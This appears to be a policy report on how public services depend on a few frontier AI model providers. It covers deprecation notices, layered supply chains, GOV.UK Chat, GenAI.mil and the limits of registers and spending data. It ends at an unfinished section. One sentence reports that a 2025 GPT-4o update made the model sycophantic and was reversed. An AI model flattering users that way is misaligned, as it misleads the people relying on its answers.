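# Hidden single points of failure when public services depend on frontier AI models

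## Public services, model APIs and single points of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops a whole service because nothing can replace it in time. Typical examples are physical, such as a hospital's only power feed or an office's only server. Public bodies have recently started using large AI models, which a few companies train and most other organisations access over the internet. A model may sort a council's post, draft a caseworker's reply or summarise a medical file. Losing it might be a nuisance or might stop the service, and the public body may not know which in advance because it may not know that the service uses a model.

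Many of these are frontier models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for very powerful models that rank among the best currently available to the public. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are the best-known families.

### How a service calls a model

A public body that uses one of these models normally reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on someone else's computers, and the public body does not hold a copy of it.

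A hypothetical benefits office receives 4,000 letters a day. A scanner turns each letter into text. The office's software adds a prompt, which is an instruction to identify the letter's category and whether it is urgent. It sends both to the model provider over the internet, with a key that identifies the paying account. The provider's systems check the key, apply their filters, run the model and return a short answer, such as "appeal, urgent". The office's software then puts the letter in the appeals queue. All this takes a few seconds.

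The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, stay with the provider or with a cloud company that hosts the model for the provider. The computers that run the model usually belong to a cloud company too, and even those located in the country that relies on them may be under foreign control. Amro Awad, an engineer quoted in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*, found plenty of computing capacity in the UK. Foreign cloud companies own nearly all of it and operate it through a "control plane", the software used to manage the machines.

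The office chooses the wording of the prompt, the data it sends, and the version of the model, while the provider decides most of the rest. Providers give versions dated names so that developers can keep requesting the same one.

Availability is the most obvious single point of failure, because the office has to wait whenever the provider's service is down. The provider also controls the filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual measures against misuse: acceptable use policies, vetting of users, and closing accounts that companies find engaged in crime. A public body is an unlikely target for any of these, but a claimant's letter about domestic violence could trip a filter designed for something else, and the office has no say in where the provider sets the threshold.

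Model versions also expire quickly by the standards of public administration. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. Anthropic gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose version name carries the date 29 September 2025, on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, but reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires. It will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. With model lifetimes this short, an office that signs a three-year software contract should expect to change models at least twice during the contract.

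Switching models can require rewriting the requests that an office's software sends, as well as changing the model's name. Many developers lower a setting called temperature, which controls randomness, so that a model sorting letters gives the same letter the same label each time. Recent Claude models reject any request that changes temperature from its default, and the API version of 21 October 2026 removed the setting. If an office moved its letter sorter from Sonnet 4.5 to the recommended replacement without rewriting the request, every letter could return an error.

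Price is another risk. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But the OECD also warns that the total bill can rise while the unit price falls, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill usage) per task. Buyers also lose bargaining power once their work depends on the model. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts with customers who have used up the tokens they bought.

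### When an aid becomes a dependency

Suppose the benefits office loses its model at nine on a Monday morning.

If the model is back online by ten, about 500 letters have piled up. The software clears them before lunch, and claimants can't tell there was an outage.

If the model is unavailable for a whole day, 4,000 letters are delayed. Most can wait, but a few are urgent, such as a tenant's request for an emergency payment to avoid eviction or an appeal that arrived on the last day allowed. A supervisor takes staff off other work to look for these letters, and whether the tenant gets help in time depends on whether anyone remembers how to identify them.

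In six months without the model, an office would receive about half a million letters over roughly 125 working days. Suppose a practised clerk can sort 400 letters a day. If the office still has the ten clerks who did the job before the model arrived, it can return to sorting by hand, at some expense, and claimants get their money. If it has kept only two, they sort 800 letters a day and the backlog grows by 3,200 a day. Claimants start missing payments in the first weeks, and by the end of the six months 400,000 letters are unread.

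The test of a dependency is what happens to a citizen's case if the model is unavailable for an hour, a day or six months. The model is an optional aid if the case still moves at an acceptable pace without it, and a single point of failure if the case stops. If an office with ten clerks can keep cases moving without the model but an office with two cannot, only the second has a single point of failure, even though both run identical software on an identical model. An assessment of the technology alone will not show this difference. It will also go out of date, because an aid can become a dependency with no change to the software when experienced clerks retire and the office does not replace them.

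The label "single point of failure" also means little without a stated length of outage. The two-clerk office can cope without the model for an hour, but not for six months. A service that used a model to rank emergency calls might fail within ten minutes.

### What makes a dependency hidden

A dependency is hidden when a public body relies on a supplier that it has no contract with, or does not know it uses. Suppose the benefits office subscribes to case-management software, and the vendor adds automatic letter sorting in a routine update. The office now uses a model it never set out to buy. The vendor gets the model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several providers.

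The office's contract names only the vendor, so the office has no claim on the model provider for notice, support or continued supply. Its software register lists the case-management product but not the model inside it. Adding the model to the register would help only partly. The procurement team may hold the contract while an analyst in the IT team knows which model the product uses, and the dependency stays hidden until someone connects the two facts. Meanwhile, the office's continuity plan might name a second vendor's product as the backup for letter sorting, even though both products run on the same model.

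Notice of a model's retirement becomes less reliable further along such a chain. Anthropic emails customers who are actively using the model on its own API. It tells customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply, and the platforms that its partners operate set their own schedules. Beyond that point, end users are notified only if the company in the middle passes the notice on. Make, which sells software for automating workflows, did so in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, telling its users that any workflow built on Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. An office whose vendor did not pass on the notice would find out only when its letters stopped being processed.

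### Few models under many services

A fragile component in one office is a local problem, but the larger worry is that thousands of offices, hospitals and banks have the same component. Bengio and colleagues, whose report had guidance from over 100 experts, discuss this risk under the heading "Widespread reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure". They argue that applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields depend on a small number of models, most of them from the United States and China. A flaw in one model can spread to every application that depends on it and so cause harm in several sectors at once. They also argue that, because the applications are scattered across sectors, neither the developer nor any regulator can easily see everything that a given model supports.

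This argument is based on the structure of the market and includes no estimate of how often such faults occur or how far they spread. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. Together the three companies receive 95%, up from 88% a year earlier. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so the ranking should be treated with caution. The figures also describe businesses rather than governments. They come from a September 2026 survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese press account of the report. Spending also overstates the three companies' share of usage. Open-weight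 models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, account for 4% of spending in Menlo's figures but 19% of usage, because they are cheap.

Other surveys differ on which provider leads. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from a16z, another venture capital firm, put OpenAI at about 56% of enterprise spending, while Menlo gave it 27% of API spending for 2025. The same three companies lead in both surveys, and for a public body worried about concentration, the small number of leading providers matters more than their order. Figures for government are scarcer, and the nearest are for financial regulators. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 48% of the regulators surveyed used OpenAI's models and 24% used no foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier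 models).

There are reasonable grounds for thinking that dependence on a few model providers is less alarming than it looks. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic" but also finds it contested: the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and developers tend to stay among the best offers at a given price for only a few months. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) count dependence on three model providers as a single point of failure. They add that most application developers keep backups with a second provider, so one company's failure would not bring down everything built on its models.

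The competition the OECD describes helps a buyer who has a year to switch. It helps a benefits office that must switch immediately only if somebody has already opened the second account, adapted the prompt and checked that the other model sorts letters equally well. The point about backups would be a better answer if it held for public services, but Trout and colleagues offer no count to support it and are writing about application developers in general. A second provider is also not a complete safeguard. Bengio and colleagues note that models from different companies may share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways.

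### Three ways to lose a model

A service can lose its model because of a technical failure, because someone decides to withdraw it, or because the model's behaviour changes while its name stays the same.

Technical failure covers outages and faults at the provider or at the cloud company that hosts its models. The letters stop and the software logs errors. Engineers at those companies are already working on a repair, and the office has to manage without the model until they finish.

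A model can be withdrawn because the provider retires the version, a contract ends, or a government intervenes. The office sees the same error messages as in an outage, but there may be nothing to repair, and waiting will not restore access. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee warned that Britain could find its access to AI "cut off at the whim of its partners". Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reported the warning in the same week that the US government ended a twelve-day hold on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

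Changed behaviour is the hardest of the three to notice, because requests still succeed. Trout and colleagues report that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025 to be more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later after many users found the model sycophantic. Requesting a dated version gives some protection until the provider retires it. But the model is only part of the system that answers a request. Afridi and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, and they conclude that "the model" and "the deployed system" have become hard to tell apart. A provider could change a router or a filter without changing the name. In the benefits office, every letter would still get a label within seconds and the dashboards would show no fault, while some appeals went into the queue for changes of address. The office might not learn of the problem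 until a claimant phoned to ask why nobody had replied.

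## The layers between a public service and the model provider

To answer that claimant, the benefits office has to find out what changed, but it can ask only the company it has a contract with, the software vendor. The vendor asks the cloud platform that hosts the model, and the platform asks the company that trained it. Each knows only what it bought and whatever its supplier mentioned. A chain like this can have up to eight layers, though a service that civil servants build themselves may have only four.

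### What each layer buys, knows and passes on

Contracts differ, so the duties described here are common commercial practice and do not bind every supplier.

The public body buys a finished service, a software licence or an account with a cloud company. It knows about whatever is named in the contract and the supplier's documents, and it can ask for more. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system and job centres, requires suppliers to provide "relevant AI and security evidence" during procurement, according to a ministerial answer of November 2026 in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). A buyer could ask at that stage which model a product contains. But a supplier could pass a security assessment without explaining what would happen to the service if the model became unavailable.

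A prime contractor, or integrator, buys software, cloud capacity and labour and assembles them into the service the public body ordered. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies, covers the outsourcing company Capita, whose contact centres were handling more than 100,000 interactions a day with human staff alone. Capita now builds its AI on Amazon Web Services (AWS) unless a client has a requirement that AWS cannot meet. Its system is built on Amazon Bedrock and uses Claude for conversation.

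When a council hires such a company to answer its phones, the contract will usually require the contractor to report on performance, disclose security incidents and name its main subcontractors. If the contractor reaches a model through its own cloud account, it may think of the model as a tool and leave it off the list of subcontractors.

Subcontractors take on part of the work, such as translating letters or testing software, and buy their own tools. The prime contractor can see their output more easily than the tools they used to produce it. Prime contractors commonly copy their own confidentiality and data protection duties into subcontracts, but they have little reason to add a duty to report model changes if their own contract has none.

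A SaaS vendor, which runs an application and rents it to customers, knows exactly which model it calls, and some vendors publish this. For example, the business-software company Infor has a help page, *Supported models*, that lists the Claude versions in its generative AI application and marks Claude 3.5 Haiku for deprecation in June 2026. Vendors often have no contractual duty to publish these details. Their firmest duty is usually to report changes in which companies handle personal data.

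Resellers buy licences and cloud credit in bulk and sell them on. They know the prices of these products but seldom their components, and they pass on the vendor's terms. Citing an analysis by Computer Weekly, The Next Web (2026) reported that £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion that Britain's public sector spent with major technology suppliers went to the largest cloud companies or their resellers. About 95% of central and local bodies spent money on these clouds in 2023/24, or 99% if software that runs on them is included. The figures cover all cloud computing and don't show how much was spent on AI, but nearly every public body already has an account or subscription through which it could start using a model.

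The cloud model platform buys the right to run other companies' models on its own computers. It gives its account holders each model's version and retirement date.

Even a large model provider such as Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity. The provider owes notice to customers on its own API, but it may know very little about public services that reach its models through a platform. It can't allow for a service it doesn't know about when it chooses a date to retire a model. The owner of the computers tells its tenants about outages and maintenance but has no contact with the council or hospital using the model. So the people at the bottom of the chain are as poorly informed as the people at the top.

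### GOV.UK Chat from the phone to the model

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot in the British government's mobile app that answers questions from official guidance. Civil servants at the Government Digital Service built it, so there is no integrator or SaaS vendor between the service and the model provider. They have also published an unusual amount about how it works. The fullest account is *GOV.UK Chat*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025 under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the UK's scheme for records of algorithmic tools.

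When someone asks the app how to get a taxpayer reference number, the app passes the question through a proxy server to the Chat application, according to *Support GOV.UK Chat*. The application rejects the question if it contains a phone number, email address or card number. Otherwise, Claude classifies it as, for example, a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer.

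For a question about guidance, a second model, Amazon's Titan, converts the words into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. A search index of roughly 700,000 passages from about 100,000 pages then finds the passages of guidance whose numbers are closest. Claude writes an answer from those passages, and a language model runs a further check for unsuitable tone or advice before the user sees anything. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average in the trials described in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

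Both models run on Bedrock inside an AWS account that the government controls, and only people with access to the account can see the data. This protects privacy well but does much less for continuity, because the government has no copy of Claude and could not keep running it if AWS or Anthropic withdrew it.

The table sets out what each component has in the way of a substitute.

| Component | Supplier in October 2025 | Substitute in the published documents |
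|---|---|---|
| Model that sorts questions, writes answers and checks them | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4), through Bedrock | Earlier versions used OpenAI's models; no standby named |
| Model that encodes text for search | Amazon (Titan) | The team tested others; no standby named |
| Search index | AWS (OpenSearch) | The prototype used another product; no standby named |
| Hosting, database and message queue | AWS | The prototype ran on other clouds; no standby named |
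| Analysis of past conversations | Google (BigQuery) | None named, but live answers do not need it |
| Route to the guidance | The GOV.UK app | GOV.UK's ordinary search and browsing |

The row for Claude contains good evidence that a public body can change model provider. *Pilot technical architecture* describes a prototype that sent its questions to OpenAI, and *Output guardrails* reports that the first checks on answers ran on GPT-4o. By October 2025 the team was evaluating Claude, according to a minister's answer to the House of Lords reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). The team also tried open-source models, and a product manager at the Government Digital Service wrote that the team chose models for their accuracy, provided that they answered quickly enough.

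But the team made this change during development, when it had time to rewrite prompts and compare answers against its test questions, and the public was not waiting. An emergency switch would be harder, partly because Claude does several jobs. If Claude stopped working, the application could not even sort greetings from questions, and a replacement would have to pass tests on sorting and checking as well as writing.

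*Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) records the Chat team's decision in July 2025 to switch from Bedrock's common interface to Anthropic's own software kit. The common interface works with models from many providers, and Bedrock customers can swap models "in and out without rewriting code", according to AWS's *Models at a glance*. But the team found that the interface lacked or did not document some of Claude's features and handled caching badly (caching avoids paying repeatedly for the fixed part of a prompt). Anthropic's kit makes it easier to test Claude on Google's cloud, which gives the team a more plausible second host for the same model, but moving to another company's model now takes new code.

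Titan could be harder to replace than the other model. The team tested several encoding models and chose Titan for its "balance of quality and infrastructure efficiency", according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Different encoding models produce numbers that are not comparable, so a new model would have to process all 700,000 passages before search worked again. A continuity plan that covered only the better-known model would omit this step.

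Losing GOV.UK Chat would currently be a small inconvenience for a citizen, because the guidance is still on the website. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that about 7,800 people asked some 15,000 questions in the first weeks after the quiet release of 26 March 2026. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) gives the app itself 563,000 registered users in May. Judged by what happens to a person's case, Chat is an aid. It could become a dependency if departments cut call-centre staff because the chatbot had reduced the number of calls, and one of the government's hopes for Chat is that it will relieve other channels. The website is also a safer fallback if Claude fails than if AWS fails, because Chat runs on the same hosting platform as other GOV.UK applications.

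### The same two suppliers under Work Hub

The Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) Work Hub helps people look for jobs and write CVs. Its AI work assistant uses Claude on Bedrock in accounts that DWP controls, according to the *Work Hub privacy policy*. Work Hub and GOV.UK Chat are therefore run by different departments, with separate teams and accounts, but use the same model family and platform. A fault in one region might affect only one of them, because DWP processes Work Hub's data in the UK, while GOV.UK Chat's 2025 entry gives AWS's Irish region, with requests that can run elsewhere in Europe. If Anthropic withdrew Claude from British customers, both services would lose it.

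DWP has published much less about how Work Hub is built. The privacy policy gives no model version, search system or alternative supplier, which is reasonable for a document of that kind. It does list the organisations with which DWP shares personal information: AWS, DeskPro, which handles messages from users, and the employers people apply to. Anthropic is not on the list, presumably because the conversations stay inside DWP's accounts. The policy mentions Claude elsewhere, but the list would be just as accurate if it did not. Someone searching such lists for dependencies would find the companies that hold data but could miss the model provider, whose withdrawal would stop the assistant.

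Other parts of government use the same platform. Cabinet Office's *Assist* describes a tool for government communications staff that calls a language model on Bedrock. The Ministry of Justice offers Bedrock to users of its analytical platform. Ministry of Justice's *ADR 006 AWS Bedrock* gives the sensible reason that AWS manages the computers, so the ministry doesn't have to. It also lists drawbacks, including a limited choice of models and delays before new ones reached every region. The ministry's engineers last reviewed it in December 2024, and the choice of models has grown a great deal since.

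Four examples are too few to estimate Bedrock's share of government AI, but they show how concentration can build up without anyone planning it. A department that already has an AWS account and staff who know how to use it will tend to get its models there too. Each department can make a sound decision without knowing what the others have chosen.

### Models that arrive without a purchase

In all of these cases, somebody in government chose a model or a platform. A public body can also end up using a model without anyone there making that choice, but clear government examples are hard to find in public documents.

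The simplest way for a public service to acquire a model is through a routine software update, as with the benefits office's letter sorter. The existing licence covers the new feature, so there is no purchase to prompt a review. Infor's help page illustrates the customer's position, since the vendor decides which models to list and when to remove them. Infor is a commercial example, and the page names no public body that acquired a model this way.

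A change of subprocessor ought to be easier to spot. A subprocessor is a company that handles personal data for a supplier that is itself handling the data for a customer. UK and EU data protection law requires the supplier to have the customer's authorisation before using one. If the customer gives a general authorisation at the start, the supplier must announce each addition or replacement so that the customer can object. The benefits office would therefore receive a notice if its case-management vendor began sending letters to a model provider for processing.

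The notice would probably go to whoever handles data protection, whose job is to check whether the data will be safe. Someone else is responsible for whether the office could still sort its post without the new company, and that person may never see the notice. There may be no notice at all if the vendor runs the model in its existing cloud account and the model provider never receives the data, as in DWP's arrangement, because the list of subprocessors might not change. No public body is named here in a documented case of either kind.

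Contractors also bring their own tools, which may include AI assistants for writing a department's code or drafting consultancy reports. Losing these assistants would normally delay a project but not interrupt the live service. Capita's contact centres are the closest documented case, and a more serious one, because the model takes part in conversations with the public. ZenML's account does not establish that any client was unaware of the model, and some clients may well have asked for it.

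Access to models is hardest to spot when a public body gets it through a reseller's bundle of licences or cloud credit, where it may be one item among dozens. The £9.9 billion figure combines direct and reseller purchases and does not separate out AI, so it can't show how often this happens.

The shortage of examples is weak evidence that these routes are rare. Public records such as tenders, contract awards and ATRS entries mostly begin with a decision, and a feature that arrives in an update produces none of them.

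### Platforms that concentrate use in the open

Governments also concentrate their AI use deliberately, by choosing a few models centrally and offering them to everyone. The largest example here is GenAI.mil, the US Department of Defense's generative AI platform. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and 80,000 users, and had 1.5 million daily users by mid-June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gave a figure of nearly 1.7 million users at the start of July.

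The platform still had no model from a second company. ChatGPT was due in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It arrived on 31 August, together with Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that both products have clearance for sensitive unclassified work.

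The expanded platform is open to 3 million military and civilian workers, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). A Pentagon official said more than 2 million people used it in a single week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These counts mix daily, weekly and unspecified totals, so they are a poor guide to the exact rate of growth.

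Even so, the platform's user base grew about twentyfold while it depended on Gemini, and the first alternative came roughly eight weeks late, even though the Pentagon had a willing supplier and faced no emergency. An organisation that plans to add a second supplier only after losing the first would be wise to prepare for months without a supplier.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the federal government, provides American civilian agencies with a platform called USAi. It offers models from several companies, so an agency can try more than one without negotiating its own contracts. Because GSA controls the platform, a single decision can affect every agency that uses it, as happened when GSA removed Claude in 2026.

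In August 2025, GSA also announced deals under which OpenAI and Anthropic would each give agencies access to their tools for $1. Edwards (2025) predicted that month, in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, that the price would lead agencies to build the tools into their work faster and on a larger scale, leaving them reliant on the two companies when something failed. The mechanism is plausible because a manager who pays $1 has no budget to defend and little reason to work out what leaving would cost. But the discounts also made it cheap to keep two suppliers, and an agency that used both and compared them on its own tasks would have been less dependent than one that paid full price for only one.

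Britain's equivalent is Humphrey, a set of tools that government engineers built for civil servants. A freedom of information request revealed which models several of them used, according to The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025). Consult, Lex and Parlex, which analyse consultations and legislation, used OpenAI's GPT. Redbox, a general assistant for tasks such as preparing briefs, used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three of the four tools therefore relied on one provider, but users could not tell this from the shared Humphrey brand.

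The government paid for Humphrey's models by usage through its existing cloud contracts, without an overall agreement with any of the AI companies, so that it could change models as better ones appeared. Without such an agreement, it may have no negotiated promise of supply from those companies. MPs are worried about the cloud contracts themselves. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) warned that the public sector depends on a few large technology companies, including AWS, Microsoft and Palantir, and that the government seems "worryingly comfortable" with this.

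There is still a good case for central platforms. Suppose 200 offices each buy their own letter-sorting software, and 120 of the products use the same model, but nobody knows how many do. When the provider retires the model, the affected offices hear from their vendors on different dates, or not at all, and each must find its own replacement. If all 200 offices share one platform, its operator knows which models they use, has one contract to enforce, and can do one security review for everybody. One team can test a replacement and switch all the offices over. Small councils would gain most, since few could afford to do that testing alone.

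However, a bad update or a withdrawal on the platform would affect all 200 offices, whereas 80 would have kept working if the offices had bought separately. Being able to switch every office in one place helps only if there is another model to switch to. A GenAI.mil user whose chat with Gemini fails can paste the question into ChatGPT, but an automated task built and tested on Gemini can't be moved until an engineer has tried it on the other model.

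## What procurement records and AI registers show

If 200 offices buy letter-sorting software separately, they can find out how many of them rely on the same model only if somebody has recorded which model each product uses. Governments publish a great deal about what they buy and, more recently, about the algorithms they use. An official preparing for the loss of a model provider such as Anthropic would want a current list of every service that would stop without it. The official could not get that list from any public record in Britain or the United States, although a few records would help to start one.

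### What British ministers can answer

MPs have asked for something like this list several times. In April 2025, one asked which language models the public sector was using. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) records the minister's reply that there were "a number" of them and that the ATRS had the details. In early 2026, another MP asked whether DSIT kept a register of AI systems across government, and a second minister, Ian Murray, also pointed to the ATRS, according to Parallel Parliament. Murray was more direct on 24 February, when an MP asked how many AI tools were in use. He said there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

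In November 2026, ministers told Parliament that the government still did not track centrally which models departments use, and that the Cabinet Office was planning a repository. A list of tools and their suppliers would often not identify the underlying model, because the supplier is often a software vendor or a cloud company. To be useful, each entry would need to include the model and its version, the platform that hosts it, and how long the service can run without the model.

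Individual departments can answer some questions better than the centre can. In November 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked two departments whether they used any open-weight model from a developer based in China. UK Parliament records show that DWP replied that it did not. The Foreign Office gave a narrower answer, recorded in UK Parliament's *China* (2026), that it does not make such models available "to staff on our cloud platforms". That answer doesn't cover models inside products that suppliers run on their own computers.

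DWP's answer covers the whole department, but a department can say no to a question like this without searching if it has a policy against Chinese models and trusts people to follow it. To answer "Which of your services use Claude?", it would need a list of the models each service uses.

Each department took eight days to reply. This suggests that a survey of the whole government is practical, but eight days is much too slow in an emergency, because after six working days without its model, the benefits office with two clerks would have about 19,000 unread letters.

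The UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track where staff use AI in writing policy documents, and it leaves individuals to verify the output, according to a freedom of information answer reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). This gap matters more for accuracy than for continuity, because losing a drafting aid would seldom stop a service.

Collecting such facts from every department is not beyond the British state. Jason Liggins, a witness at a committee hearing published by UK Parliament, explained that every department must report each year how much electricity its IT uses, so that the government can calculate the carbon emissions. A similar annual return could ask about models. (The electricity figures themselves are no help, since a hosted model uses its electricity in somebody else's data centre.)

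### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

Ministers repeatedly cite the ATRS, whose repository held 157 records by 23 November 2026. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gathered an earlier set of 136 records into one dataset and counted 73 public bodies among the publishers. DSIT and DWP had the most, with six records each. Parallel Parliament shows that a minister put the total at "over 36" in November 2025, a figure that appears to have been out of date.

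The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires records only from central government departments and from those agencies and other arm's-length bodies that serve or routinely deal with the public. The requirement covers tools that have reached at least the pilot stage and either interact directly with the public or have "a significant influence" on decisions that affect people.

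The benefits office's letter sorter would need a record if DWP ran it, because the policy counts prioritising cases as influence and mentions tools that process what people submit. A council running the same software would not have to publish one, because the standard is only a recommendation for councils and the rest of the wider public sector, according to Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. Tesseract's 73 publishers are equal to about one-fifteenth of the more than 1,100 public organisations covered by The Next Web's cloud figures.

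The policy also excludes internal tools. Its examples include staff using Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings, a chatbot for internal IT support, and software that fills in administrative documents. The exclusion is reasonable for a standard meant to tell citizens about algorithms that affect them, but it is poorly suited to continuity planning. If caseworkers can reset their passwords only through the IT chatbot, losing the chatbot's model could lock them out of the benefits system, yet the chatbot would have no ATRS record.

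The standard is a policy, not a law, Murray explained in Parallel Parliament, but a team that requests a budget for a tool the standard covers must commit to publishing a record before it gets the funds. This is a sensible way to enforce the standard for new projects, but it doesn't reach models that arrive in software updates, because nobody requests a budget for them.

Even when a record exists, it may not name the model. Teams can leave out anything they could refuse to release under freedom of information law, for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality. The policy usually advises teams to give less detail rather than withhold the whole record, for example by publishing "a broad summary of how a tool works" instead of its architecture. A team with good grounds for caution could therefore comply by describing the model as "a large language model hosted in the cloud".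 However, the policy warns departments against overusing the commercial exemption and tells them to make the expected openness clear when they invite bids. According to Parallel Parliament, suppliers must also provide enough information for the records.

Records also go out of date. GOV.UK Chat's entry from October 2025 names Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic withdrew from its own API in June 2026. The scope policy requires an updated record when a tool is retired, but not when its model changes.

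Even so, an official who heard that Anthropic was about to cut off British customers should search the ATRS first. Checking 157 records for "Claude" takes minutes and would find real services, with descriptions of what they do and who is responsible for them. The list would be partial and only as current as each record's last edit, and the official would still have to ring each team to find out whether its service would stop.

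### Why spending data misleads

Spending records cover many more public bodies than the ATRS, since every public body pays its suppliers, but they are less useful for finding models.

*Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that 99% of public bodies pay for the largest clouds, directly or through other software. This figure doesn't distinguish between a council whose website is on AWS and one whose emergency housing line would stop working without Claude.

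The spending figures are also hard to interpret. The Next Web reports that the Ministry of Defence (£1.09 billion) and HM Revenue & Customs (£1.01 billion) spent the most. But its £17.7 billion total for major technology suppliers is larger than the public sector's entire IT spending in the year to March 2024. Tussell, a company that tracks public contracts and invoices, put that spending at £16.9 billion, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Bytes Technology Group and Softcat dominate £3.7bn public sector VAR market* (2025). The Next Web's £9.9 billion for the largest cloud companies and their resellers is also far above the "more than £1 billion" a year that a government review quoted in *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025) gives for cloud.

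Part of a total can't exceed the total, so these figures must cover different things. The £9.9 billion probably includes much that is not cloud computing, such as office software and other products the resellers sold.

The competition regulator had similar trouble in its inquiry into the cloud market, where it could not precisely measure the public sector's share of cloud revenue (*Appendix K Public sector procurement*).

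Invoices can also hide which AI company a public body depends on, because they name only the direct supplier. Tussell's *Tech Titans Webinar 2025* (2025) ranks the 150 technology companies that earn the most from the public sector, which together take 84% of the spending. It identifies technology suppliers by industry codes, contract keywords and manual checks, then ranks them by direct revenue from published invoices. Direct revenue is a fair measure of who gets paid, but resellers took £3.7 billion of the £16.9 billion spent, more than a fifth. If a council buys cloud credit from a reseller and spends some of it on Claude through Bedrock, the council's invoice names the reseller. The reseller pays AWS and AWS pays Anthropic, so a search of the council's payments for "Anthropic" would not find this spending.

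The model may also cost too little to appear in published spending records. Suppose each letter to the benefits office, including the prompt, uses 1,500 tokens, and the model costs £1 per million tokens. Sorting 4,000 letters a day then uses six million tokens and costs £6, or about £1,500 over a working year. British central departments publish individual payments above £25,000, and English councils publish those above £500. Even if the office pays the provider directly, its monthly bill of roughly £126 falls below both thresholds. But the two-clerk office can't function without the model, so the amount spent on a supplier is a poor guide to how much harm losing it would do.

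Nobody in central government adds up AI spending. A minister told the House of Lords that DSIT does not collate it across departments because each department is responsible for its own, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained more broadly in June 2026 that "inadequate data on digital spend" prevents the government from making informed decisions. Better spending data would help with budgets and bargaining, but its main use for continuity is to show which integrators, resellers and cloud companies an official should question.

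### Looking from the outside

Computer Weekly's *Data dive* examined the public internet records of 19 government departments and 10 councils instead of relying on invoices. Every organisation with a website or email has entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. These entries can show which company handles its email, where its websites run, and which outside services are allowed to send email in its name. The journalists collected these entries, looked up who owned the network addresses, and used pattern-matching software to assign each connection to a supplier.

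Of the 2,823 connections found, Microsoft had 466, Google 264 and AWS 137, together 31% of the total. Computer Weekly attributed 1,894 of the connections to government's own or local infrastructure. The Next Web's summary that the three companies control "the vast majority" of the connections is right only if those are excluded, which raises their share to 93%.

Researchers can use the method without anyone's permission and repeat it later to see what has changed. It can also reveal suppliers that a department has forgotten. But it only maps the edge of an organisation's network. When the letter sorter sends a request to Bedrock, the request leaves no trace in the office's public DNS entries. Computer Weekly's data is therefore good evidence about email and hosting, but it provides almost no evidence about models.

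### American award data and AI inventories

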